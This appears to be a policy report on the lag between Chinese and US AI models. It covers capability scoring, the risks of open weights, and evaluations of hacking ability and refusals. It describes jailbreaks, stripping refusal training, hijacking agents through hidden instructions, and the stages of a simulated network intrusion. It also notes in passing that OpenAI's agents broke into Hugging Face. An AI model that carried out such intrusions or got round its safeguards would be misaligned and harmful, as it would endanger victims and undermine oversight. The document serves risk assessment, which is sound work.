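Suppose one model is 400 points weaker than another. On a task that the stronger model solves half the time, the stronger model's odds are 1, so the weaker model's odds are 0.1. To turn odds back into a probability, we divide them by one plus themselves, and 0.1 / 1.1 is about 9%. The same 400 points look quite different on easier tasks:

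| Stronger model's chance of success | Its odds | Weaker model's odds | Weaker model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 | 91% |

On the easiest task, the two models are only eight percentage points apart. Two models can therefore score almost the same on an easy test even if one is much more capable, so tests on which every leading model gets a nearly perfect score are a poor way to judge the gap between countries.

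In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI estimated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 at 999, V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at 749. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. V4 Pro should solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving, and about 24% of those that Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving. V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is within the margin of error.

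### From points to months

CAISI next plots each model's ability against its release date. It counts a model as part of its country's frontier only if the model's ability is higher than that of every earlier model from that country, so other models don't affect the trend.

CAISI then fits a straight trend line to each country's records using least squares, a standard method that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. In the GLM-5.2 report, the lines begin with OpenAI's o1 because frontier models started to support reasoning then. A shaded band around each line contains the plausible alternatives. At the 95% confidence level, CAISI rejects any straight line that leaves the band at any point.

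A Chinese model's lag is the number of months between the date the US line reached the same ability and the Chinese model's release. Suppose, as an invented example, that the US line stood at 400 points on 1 January 2025 and rose by 50 points a month, reaching 800 on 1 September 2025. A Chinese model released on 1 May 2026 with 800 points would be eight months behind. By then the US line would have reached 1,200, so the score gap would be 400 points and the US odds would be ten times as high.

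The same example shows how uncertainty in the score affects the lag. CAISI's 95% interval for V4 Pro is plus or minus 28 points, which at 50 points a month is a little over two weeks either way. The position of the US line is also uncertain, so the true margin is larger. The eight-month estimate is best read as "well over half a year", and a difference of a few weeks between two estimates probably isn't meaningful.

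A simpler method is to find the US model with the closest score and use its release date, as in the comparison between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the drawbacks of both methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Developers release models only every few weeks or months, so an exact match is rare. Using the next US model above the Chinese one understates the lag, and using the next one below overstates it. A trend line avoids this problem but can hide a sudden change of pace.

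Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary score for it on Epoch AI's index from the results available at the time. The score fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months. On another popular index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months when measured against individual models and 2.9 months when measured with trend lines.

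The choice of index therefore mattered more than the choice of method. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so it measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. Epoch AI's index also adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark. These are sensible reasons to prefer Epoch AI's index, but the Artificial Analysis index is still respectable, and it put Kimi K3 less than two months behind the nearest American models, which counts against the "months behind" view.

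All these figures measure how long ago US models were as good as the Chinese model is now. scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best US model. The two are equal only if both countries progress at the same speed. In the invented example, the 400-point gap is eight months of US progress, but if Chinese models gain 40 points a month, they will need ten months to gain those 400 points. The forward-looking gap is more useful for estimating how much time there is to prepare, but it is a forecast, so nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

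### What a single ability score leaves out

The most important assumption in CAISI's method is that one number can describe a model's ability. If Model A has a higher θ than Model B, the equation gives A a better chance of success on every task, from solving a geometry problem to breaking into a computer network. The equation also ranks tasks in the same order of difficulty for every model, so models can differ only in how difficult a task they can complete.

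CAISI's own results don't quite fit this assumption. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests, although its overall score is 199 points lower and the assumption implies that it should do worse on all nine. It did much worse on PortBench, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the cyber benchmark. The overall score combines results from subjects in which V4 Pro had roughly caught up and subjects in which it was far behind.

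The one-parameter model also assumes that every task distinguishes strong AI systems from weak ones equally well. Epoch AI's index relaxes this assumption by giving each benchmark a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. Like most IRT models, CAISI's model treats each result as independent once ability and difficulty are known. If a system has learned one trick that solves twenty similar puzzles, the fit counts its solutions as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

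CAISI says it chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts results well, which is a reasonable defence for a summary of general capability. AI 800-3, NIST's 2026 report on the statistics of AI evaluation, discusses the benefits of a related family of models, provided they are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions suit the data. One dimension may suit the data well enough for ranking models overall, but it is a much less reliable guide to any single danger.

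Suppose that US models gain 50 points a month in both biology and hacking, and that a Chinese model is 100 points behind in biology and 500 behind in hacking. The average gap is 300 points, or six months. But the model is two months behind in biology and ten in hacking, so a biosecurity official who relied on the average would overestimate the warning time by four months.

Some evidence suggests that the lag differs by domain. When CAISI fitted a separate IRT model to the cyber results, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which makes the cyber lag about four months instead of six. UK AISI also reported a narrower cyber gap for open-weight models in 2026 than the six to 10 months it had measured for the previous year's models.

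The overall score is even less direct evidence of biological weapons and loss-of-control risk. None of the 15 benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report measures how much a model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether it could escape human control. The closest are academic science questions. General ability probably helps with dangerous tasks, since a model that can't plan or follow a technical argument won't be much use to a weapons maker. The overall lag is therefore a fair starting guess, but a direct test of the dangerous skill should replace it wherever one exists.

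### Why China can look closer than it is

The measured lag is around half a year, yet many Americans believe that China has nearly caught up. Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asks why in her December 2026 essay for the newsletter *ChinaTalk*. She starts from an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that democracies should "pace" AI by slowing its development, but by no more than their lead over China allows. The size of the lead would then determine how cautious the United States can be. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

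Her explanation is that most people don't judge by benchmarks alone. They also count what she calls the "but China" bundle of other Chinese strengths, real or supposed. Some, such as talent, electricity and data, feed into AI development. Others, such as commercial products, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy, come after it. A person can accept that China is behind on every index and still believe that one of these strengths will soon put it ahead.

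Qian thinks the strengths that feed into development are mostly overrated:

- On talent, well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Salaries at Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of those at American ones.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips.
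- Chinese is the language of only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries begin training on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Gains at the frontier also come increasingly from later stages of training, which need specialised data that China's young data industry is less able to supply.

She thinks the common mistake is to treat a resource as an existing capability. China's electricity and engineers may matter a great deal over ten years, but she expects them to change little over the months that a deliberate slowdown might last, because chips are the tighter limit.

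This is a good reply to people who infer from China's resources that its models must be about to overtake American ones. Her psychological claim, that fear of losing a race makes Americans overreact to selective evidence, is harder to test, and even if true, it would not show that the fear is mistaken. Her argument therefore has to rest on the evidence about chips, talent and data, which concerns China's chances of taking the lead.

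Qian's argument is less reassuring about catastrophic risk. She relies on Epoch AI's index, which measures general capability and so, like CAISI's overall score, is limited as evidence about pathogens or cyberattacks. A country can also stay seven months behind indefinitely and still reach every dangerous level of capability. Someone who accepts all of Qian's figures could reasonably worry that seven months is too little time to secure hospitals and power grids against a model that anyone can download.

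## The case that safeguards and open release matter more than the lag

Someone who thinks seven months is too little time is judging Chinese models by what they can do, whatever American models can do by then. The argument runs as follows:

1. The harm a model can help to cause depends on its absolute capability. The existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't make it less capable.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
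3. People who have the weights can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.
4. A lag therefore only delays the day when a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone. It buys defenders time.

Absolute capability clearly matters most in biology, but in hacking, how attackers' capability compares with defenders' also matters. If banks use a stronger model to find and fix their security flaws before attackers get a weaker one, the attackers will have less to exploit, so a lead in cybersecurity can reduce the harm as well as postpone it.

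Nobody can recall open weights once they are published. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists what the developer of a closed model can still do after release: detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up these options. The loss matters most when a model proves more dangerous than its developer believed, which can happen because test scores show only the minimum a model can do.

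Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An open Chinese model adds less danger if attackers can already get the same help from a closed American one. But xAI and Google can fix their models, so attackers may lose a jailbreak at any time.

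UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. The institute put the lag in cyber at four to seven months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. If the lag held, open models would reach that level between August and November. But the institute warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump.

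The lag is only useful if defenders can finish their repairs before it ends. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, points out that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. Preparation is harder still in biology, because no software update will protect people from a new pathogen.

### Who makes the argument, and where they differ

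Papadatos states the view most generally. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," he told reporters, meaning that the most dangerous model need not be the most capable one. He objects to anyone openly releasing dangerous capabilities, including American companies. UK AISI also compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but it is more cautious than Papadatos. It limits its conclusions to cyber and wants to balance the risks of open release against what it considers real benefits.

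*Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler's June report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies the argument to China. Remler, a former AI adviser at the State Department, says that relative rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He wants them to ask whether a Chinese system has crossed a particular threshold, such as being able to run a cyber campaign on its own. He also wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release. When he wrote, it had published only three, each weeks or months late.

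But Remler thinks the most serious risks come from the Chinese state, which can use the models for hacking, surveillance and military planning, and to gain leverage over countries that depend on them. Better refusals would do little about these risks, since a government can presumably get an unrestricted version from the developer. Keeping the weights private wouldn't solve the problem either. *Red Lines* therefore measures risk the way SaferAI does but focuses on a different threat.

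Judging models in absolute terms doesn't always give alarming results. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of parts of the report, includes its assessment of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all from 2025. These models could handle common and fairly direct hacking tasks but needed human guidance to exploit flaws in several steps. GPT-5 could complete some tasks that usually need a mid-level operator. Remler expected Chinese systems to reach that level at some point in 2026, which implies that the three he assessed had not yet reached it.

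One of his headline figures is CAISI's 2025 finding, cited by CNAS, that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The finding concerns hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document to make the agent act against its own user. Hijacking endangers whoever deploys the agent, but the finding is little evidence of how much the model would help an attacker who asked it directly. It also doesn't hold for every Chinese model. CAISI later tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded.

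The fourth source is a joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. In its foreword, the two Republican chairmen go further than the other sources and dispute the lag itself. They write that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", particularly cybersecurity. They also fear dependence on Chinese AI models, which they compare to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

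The foreword describes how an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were well behind the frontier, so the case supports the claim that a trailing model can play a part in a serious attack. However, it is unclear how much the model contributed, and a skilled attacker might have succeeded with older tools.

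The committees do not object to open release itself. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they recommend a "national American open-weight initiative", with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. But an American open-weight model with the same hacking ability would also be impossible to recall. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says the committees' proposed bans would cover federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These bans would reduce dependence on Chinese models but would not stop a criminal from downloading one.

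In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Uren (2026) supports the American initiative but calls the report's account of specific risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss security problems in Chinese models, and he replies that this is presumably true of any AI system. His criticism is fair, but it concerns companies that adopt the models and doesn't address the argument about attackers who use them.

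### What GLM-5.2 refused

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a good test of the argument because two organisations measured its safeguards as well as its capabilities.

| Test | Tester | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose | CAISI | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks that involve building a working exploit | CAISI | Refused none |
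| Sensitive biology questions | CAISI | Answered more often, and in more detail, than the US models tested, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks | SaferAI | Refused none |

CAISI's two cyber results appear to conflict, probably because the tests measured different things. The 30 malicious requests stated their purpose openly. The exploit tasks gave the model a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. Security teams also do this work to learn how serious a flaw is, so the request alone doesn't show whether an attacker or a defender is asking. CAISI counted the messages exchanged before a model refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300. It concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with offensive work when a request isn't overtly malicious.

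SaferAI's result fits this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test, according to The Next Web. The biology results agree less well, since CAISI found some refusals and SaferAI found none, but the two used different questions. CAISI's biology test also measured only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the detail was accurate, so it isn't evidence that the extra detail would help anyone make a weapon.

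CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with their providers' filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone with a downloaded copy would. This is the right comparison for measuring what a user can obtain from each model, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model to refuse more. Z.ai's own service might also block more than the downloaded model does. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, but a determined attacker could remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

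Some rough arithmetic shows how filters can reverse a ranking. With system-level safeguards off, GPT-5.5 captured 40.7% of the available points on ExploitBench, the public benchmark from which CAISI took its 10 exploit tasks. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. Suppose that the filters on the public version of GPT-5.5 stopped a random share of that work. Its score would fall to GLM-5.2's level once they stopped about 47%:

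40.7 × (1 − 0.47) ≈ 21.6

If the filters stopped any more than that, GLM-5.2 would be the more useful of the two to an attacker, despite being about half as capable by this measure. Real filters don't act at random, so a filter may prevent the whole exploit by blocking an early step, or prevent very little if it misses the hardest one. The filters also don't hinder customers whom OpenAI has approved for fuller access.

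### If a Chinese model matches a US model that its developer considered dangerous

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI says whether GLM-5.2 has reached a threshold like OpenAI's High, and The Next Web notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for it. One way to estimate the model's level is to use OpenAI's ratings of its own models. If OpenAI placed one of them at High and a Chinese model performs as well, the Chinese model should be at High too.

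OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in its February 2026 system card. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. If similar performance implies the same rating, GLM-5.2 is also High. OpenAI's rules require strong safeguards before it deploys such a model, yet anyone can download GLM-5.2.

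OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex was a precaution. If it means only that OpenAI could not rule out High capability, then a matching score means only that nobody can rule it out for GLM-5.2. This weaker conclusion still matters because OpenAI considered the same uncertainty a good enough reason to add protections, and a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 has none of the filters or monitoring that OpenAI could use.

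The two models may also match only on the tests that people have run. In UK AISI's longer simulated attacks on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. A model can reach High either by automating whole operations or by finding and exploiting useful flaws. Short tasks are a poor guide to whether it can automate whole operations, though they are more relevant to whether it can find and exploit flaws.

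SecureWorld's *Alert* shows how the inference can go wrong. It reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, and suggested that restricting Mythos had therefore failed to slow adversaries' access to an equivalent. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* was more careful, accepting GLM-5.2 as a serious model for vulnerability analysis but saying that the public results did not prove a match in creating exploits or in end-to-end attacks. CAISI's results support that distinction, with Mythos Preview scoring 57.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scoring 21.4%.

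The same thing happened with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the scores that Z.ai published in August 2026:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (detecting vulnerabilities) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack-development tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

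Anyone who saw only the CyberGym row would conclude that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5.

Unequal elicitation is a further problem. A developer that rates its own model may use special tools and a large budget, while an outside tester usually gives every model the same modest setup. Suppose two models both score 40 in the outside test, but with full effort the American model reaches 70 and the Chinese one 50. The matching scores would then be weak evidence that the Chinese model deserves the American model's rating. The error can also go the other way. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its tools to them.

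The House Homeland Security Committee relies on a better version of the inference. In September 2026, an unnamed American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could autonomously build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which the committee describes as a model deemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier. The report concerns exploit building, where GLM-5.2 had fallen short, and five months is within the window implied by UK AISI's lag estimate. Z.ai's own score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two testers may have used different settings. But an American developer has a commercial interest in raising alarm about a cheap Chinese rival, and "too dangerous for general release" describes a decision about one product, not a defined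 level of capability.

The inference is a reason to test a Chinese model directly for the ability in question, and to take precautions until the results are in, but it can't replace the test.

### What open release is good for

Critics of open release have to weigh its dangers against its many ordinary uses. UK AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately, without sending data to the developer, and adapt them to particular tasks. The developer can't alter or withdraw a model that a business depends on, though for the same reason it can't recall a dangerous one. Some safety research, including some of UK AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

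Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, showing that open-weight models received 60% of its American token requests in August 2026 (tokens are the chunks of text that models process). Most of those models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A rule against open release would therefore raise costs for many companies that have nothing to do with hacking or pathogens.

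Defenders use these models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. Hugging Face also has many AI engineers, which makes it an unusually capable defender, so we can infer little from its success about how a hospital would cope. A scheme for vetted users could have given Hugging Face a similar model without giving one to everybody, although filters and application processes can hinder defenders during an emergency.

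*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a model's openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Most models could then remain open, and developers would hold back only the few that tests showed to be dangerous. This would answer many of the economic objections. It would also depend heavily on the accuracy of the tests, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken decision to withhold, cannot be reversed.

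### Chinese developers' limits and the debate in China

Z.ai has tried a mild form of staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.ai also started a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

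*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. The two-week delay is short compared with a lag of four to seven months, and extra refusal training won't constrain anyone who can remove it. The delay could still do some good if the maintainers of those 269 projects used it to fix the flaws. It also set a precedent, because a leading Chinese developer publicly treated hacking ability as a reason to delay releasing weights.

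Concordia AI reported on 29 October 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi was also curbing cyber offence. Any limits on Moonshot's own service don't apply to copies of Kimi models that people have already downloaded.

The Chinese government has so far favoured openness, with some unease. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, urging his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" but also warning about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the lack of intervention that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open release has brought Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may have earned China some goodwill. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, says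 Chinese AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

Some Chinese readers also distrust the American warnings. The editors who introduced the translation of *Red Lines* on Huxiu called it a product of confrontational thinking, written to lobby for action against China. That may fairly describe its purpose, but it doesn't answer the claim that a capable model with removable safeguards can help criminals anywhere, including in China.

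Chinese specialists are also debating that question. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a discussion from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), covers both the value of open models as global public goods and their safety. In September Concordia AI published an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open-weight models, and in October it said that new Chinese export controls on AI did not mean the end of open release. The House committees, however, say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did so before the weights were public, the effect on misuse abroad could be much the same whether it acted for safety or to protect a commercial or strategic advantage.

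## How the systems compare in cyberattack capability

Testers can measure hacking better than other dangerous capabilities because a computer can often check the result, such as whether the model retrieved a hidden file. The British and American institutes, Anthropic and the security firm Irregular all published results for Chinese models in the second half of 2026. In most of these tests the best Chinese model did about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. But the Chinese models rarely finished the longest and hardest attacks, which the leading American models finished quite often.

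### Three kinds of test

Each short task tests one or two skills, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation or cryptography. UK AISI has 96 such tasks and grades them by the experience a person would need, from a data analyst who knows little about security to an expert with more than ten years in the field. An institute can run many short tasks cheaply, so the comparison is fairly precise. But a model that passes them may still be unable to combine the skills in a long operation.

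In exploit-development tasks, the model starts from a known flaw and must build a working attack. The main one is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and earns credit for up to 16 milestones. The early ones include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. ExploitBench doesn't test whether the model could have found the flaw itself, and 41 flaws in one product are a narrow sample.

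Anthropic's researchers consider this stage especially important. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried less about Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into attack building blocks and join those into a complete attack.

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are the tests most like a real intrusion. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a fictional company with about 20 computers. The institute thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the model begins with reconnaissance and attacks on web pages, then steals passwords, moves from machine to machine, compromises the system that builds the company's software, and removes the data. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much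 less than half the work.

The simulation is also easier than most real targets. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and the designers have made sure that an attack route exists. There are no defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in the British tests

In July 2026, UK AISI compared models on 70 of its short tasks, a subset that let it include older models, and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched the same closed models when the institute used all 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as much text per task.

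GLM-5.2's match held at all four difficulty levels, but it is least certain at expert level, which matters most. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at that level, so solving one more or one fewer would change an expert-level score by 12.5 percentage points.

Both Chinese models did worse on "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when new. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Mythos 5, and both came close to finishing.

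Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that the network results are weaker because open models can look strong on the surface but lack some of closed models' ability to generalise. A long attack would expose this weakness, because the model has to deal with situations its training didn't cover. The results are consistent with this theory but don't establish it. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it didn't know how to hack the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan.

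The Chinese models were much cheaper to run, at the developers' advertised prices:

| What UK AISI priced | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length network attempt | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One full-length network attempt | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
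| A short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro has some chance of succeeding each time, and not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which it built from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges on an Arizona State University platform. It switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. The scores are the percentages of milestones reached on ExploitBench and challenges solved on CTF-Archive.

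| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 came last among the fully tested models on both benchmarks, but how far behind it was depended on the test and the rival. On the capture-the-flag challenges, it was nine points behind Opus 4.8 and 31 points behind GPT-5.5. The American models also ranked differently on the two tests. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind it at capture-the-flag, so "the US level" in hacking combines the strengths of different models.

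CAISI found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in hacking. That is compatible with these deficits, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out between those two models.

The gap was also wide in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives CAISI's scores on CyBench, the capture-the-flag benchmark that Concordia AI also uses. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5, released the same month, solved 74%.

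### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced it, and updated them on 12 August. Moonshot had not yet released the weights when they tested the model, and the way it was hosted meant they could run only some of their tests. They again switched off the American models' filters.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which takes the figures from the institutes' charts. The gap was widest at the highest level, arbitrary code execution, which the American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and neither Chinese model achieved on any.

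On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded from this that it could autonomously attack small and weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so by a standard calculation its true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. The one success does show that it can complete the full attack, because a model is unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck.

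The Decoder also suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude. Claude's filters block advanced hacking, so this would explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on these hacking tests.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint assessment, although both used the same 41 flaws. A difference in setup is a more likely explanation than chance. CAISI says it rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software for the earlier report, switched on a feature called AutoNudge and limited the model to 300 messages per task. The joint assessment doesn't state its settings. If the standard error of both scores is 0.9 points, as it appears to be for the first, chance would produce a difference of at least three points only about one time in 50.

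A three-point difference doesn't matter much here, but scores from different testers can differ by far more. Concordia's highest CyBench score for any model in its first report was 40, whereas CAISI had measured 74 for GPT-5, though they may have tested different models or different parts of the benchmark. Kimi K3's 32.2% is therefore best compared with the other scores in the joint assessment.

### Why the same results look both close and far

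People who think China is close behind can cite Kimi K3, a Chinese model that completed a full network attack in July 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, released in April, was only the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulations. Kimi K3 therefore matched this about three months after GPT-5.5's release.

People who think China is far behind can cite reliability as evidence. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

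Rapid American progress is part of the explanation. The large jump in April opened a wide gap in scores but did not lengthen the time lag.

The rest comes from how testers count success. Here are four ways to compare Kimi K3 with the leading American models, all using figures from the joint assessment:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Kimi K3's result as a share of the US result |
|---|---|---|---|
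| Average step reached on the network | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| ExploitBench milestones reached | 32.2% | 76.2% | 42% |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 | 14–17% |
| Flaws taken to full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

Kimi K3 looks much better on the measures that give credit for partial progress. It looks worst on the ones that count only finished attacks, because small weaknesses add up over a long chain of steps. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has the same chance of getting through each step, and that one failure ends the attack. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is then

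P(finish) = p³²

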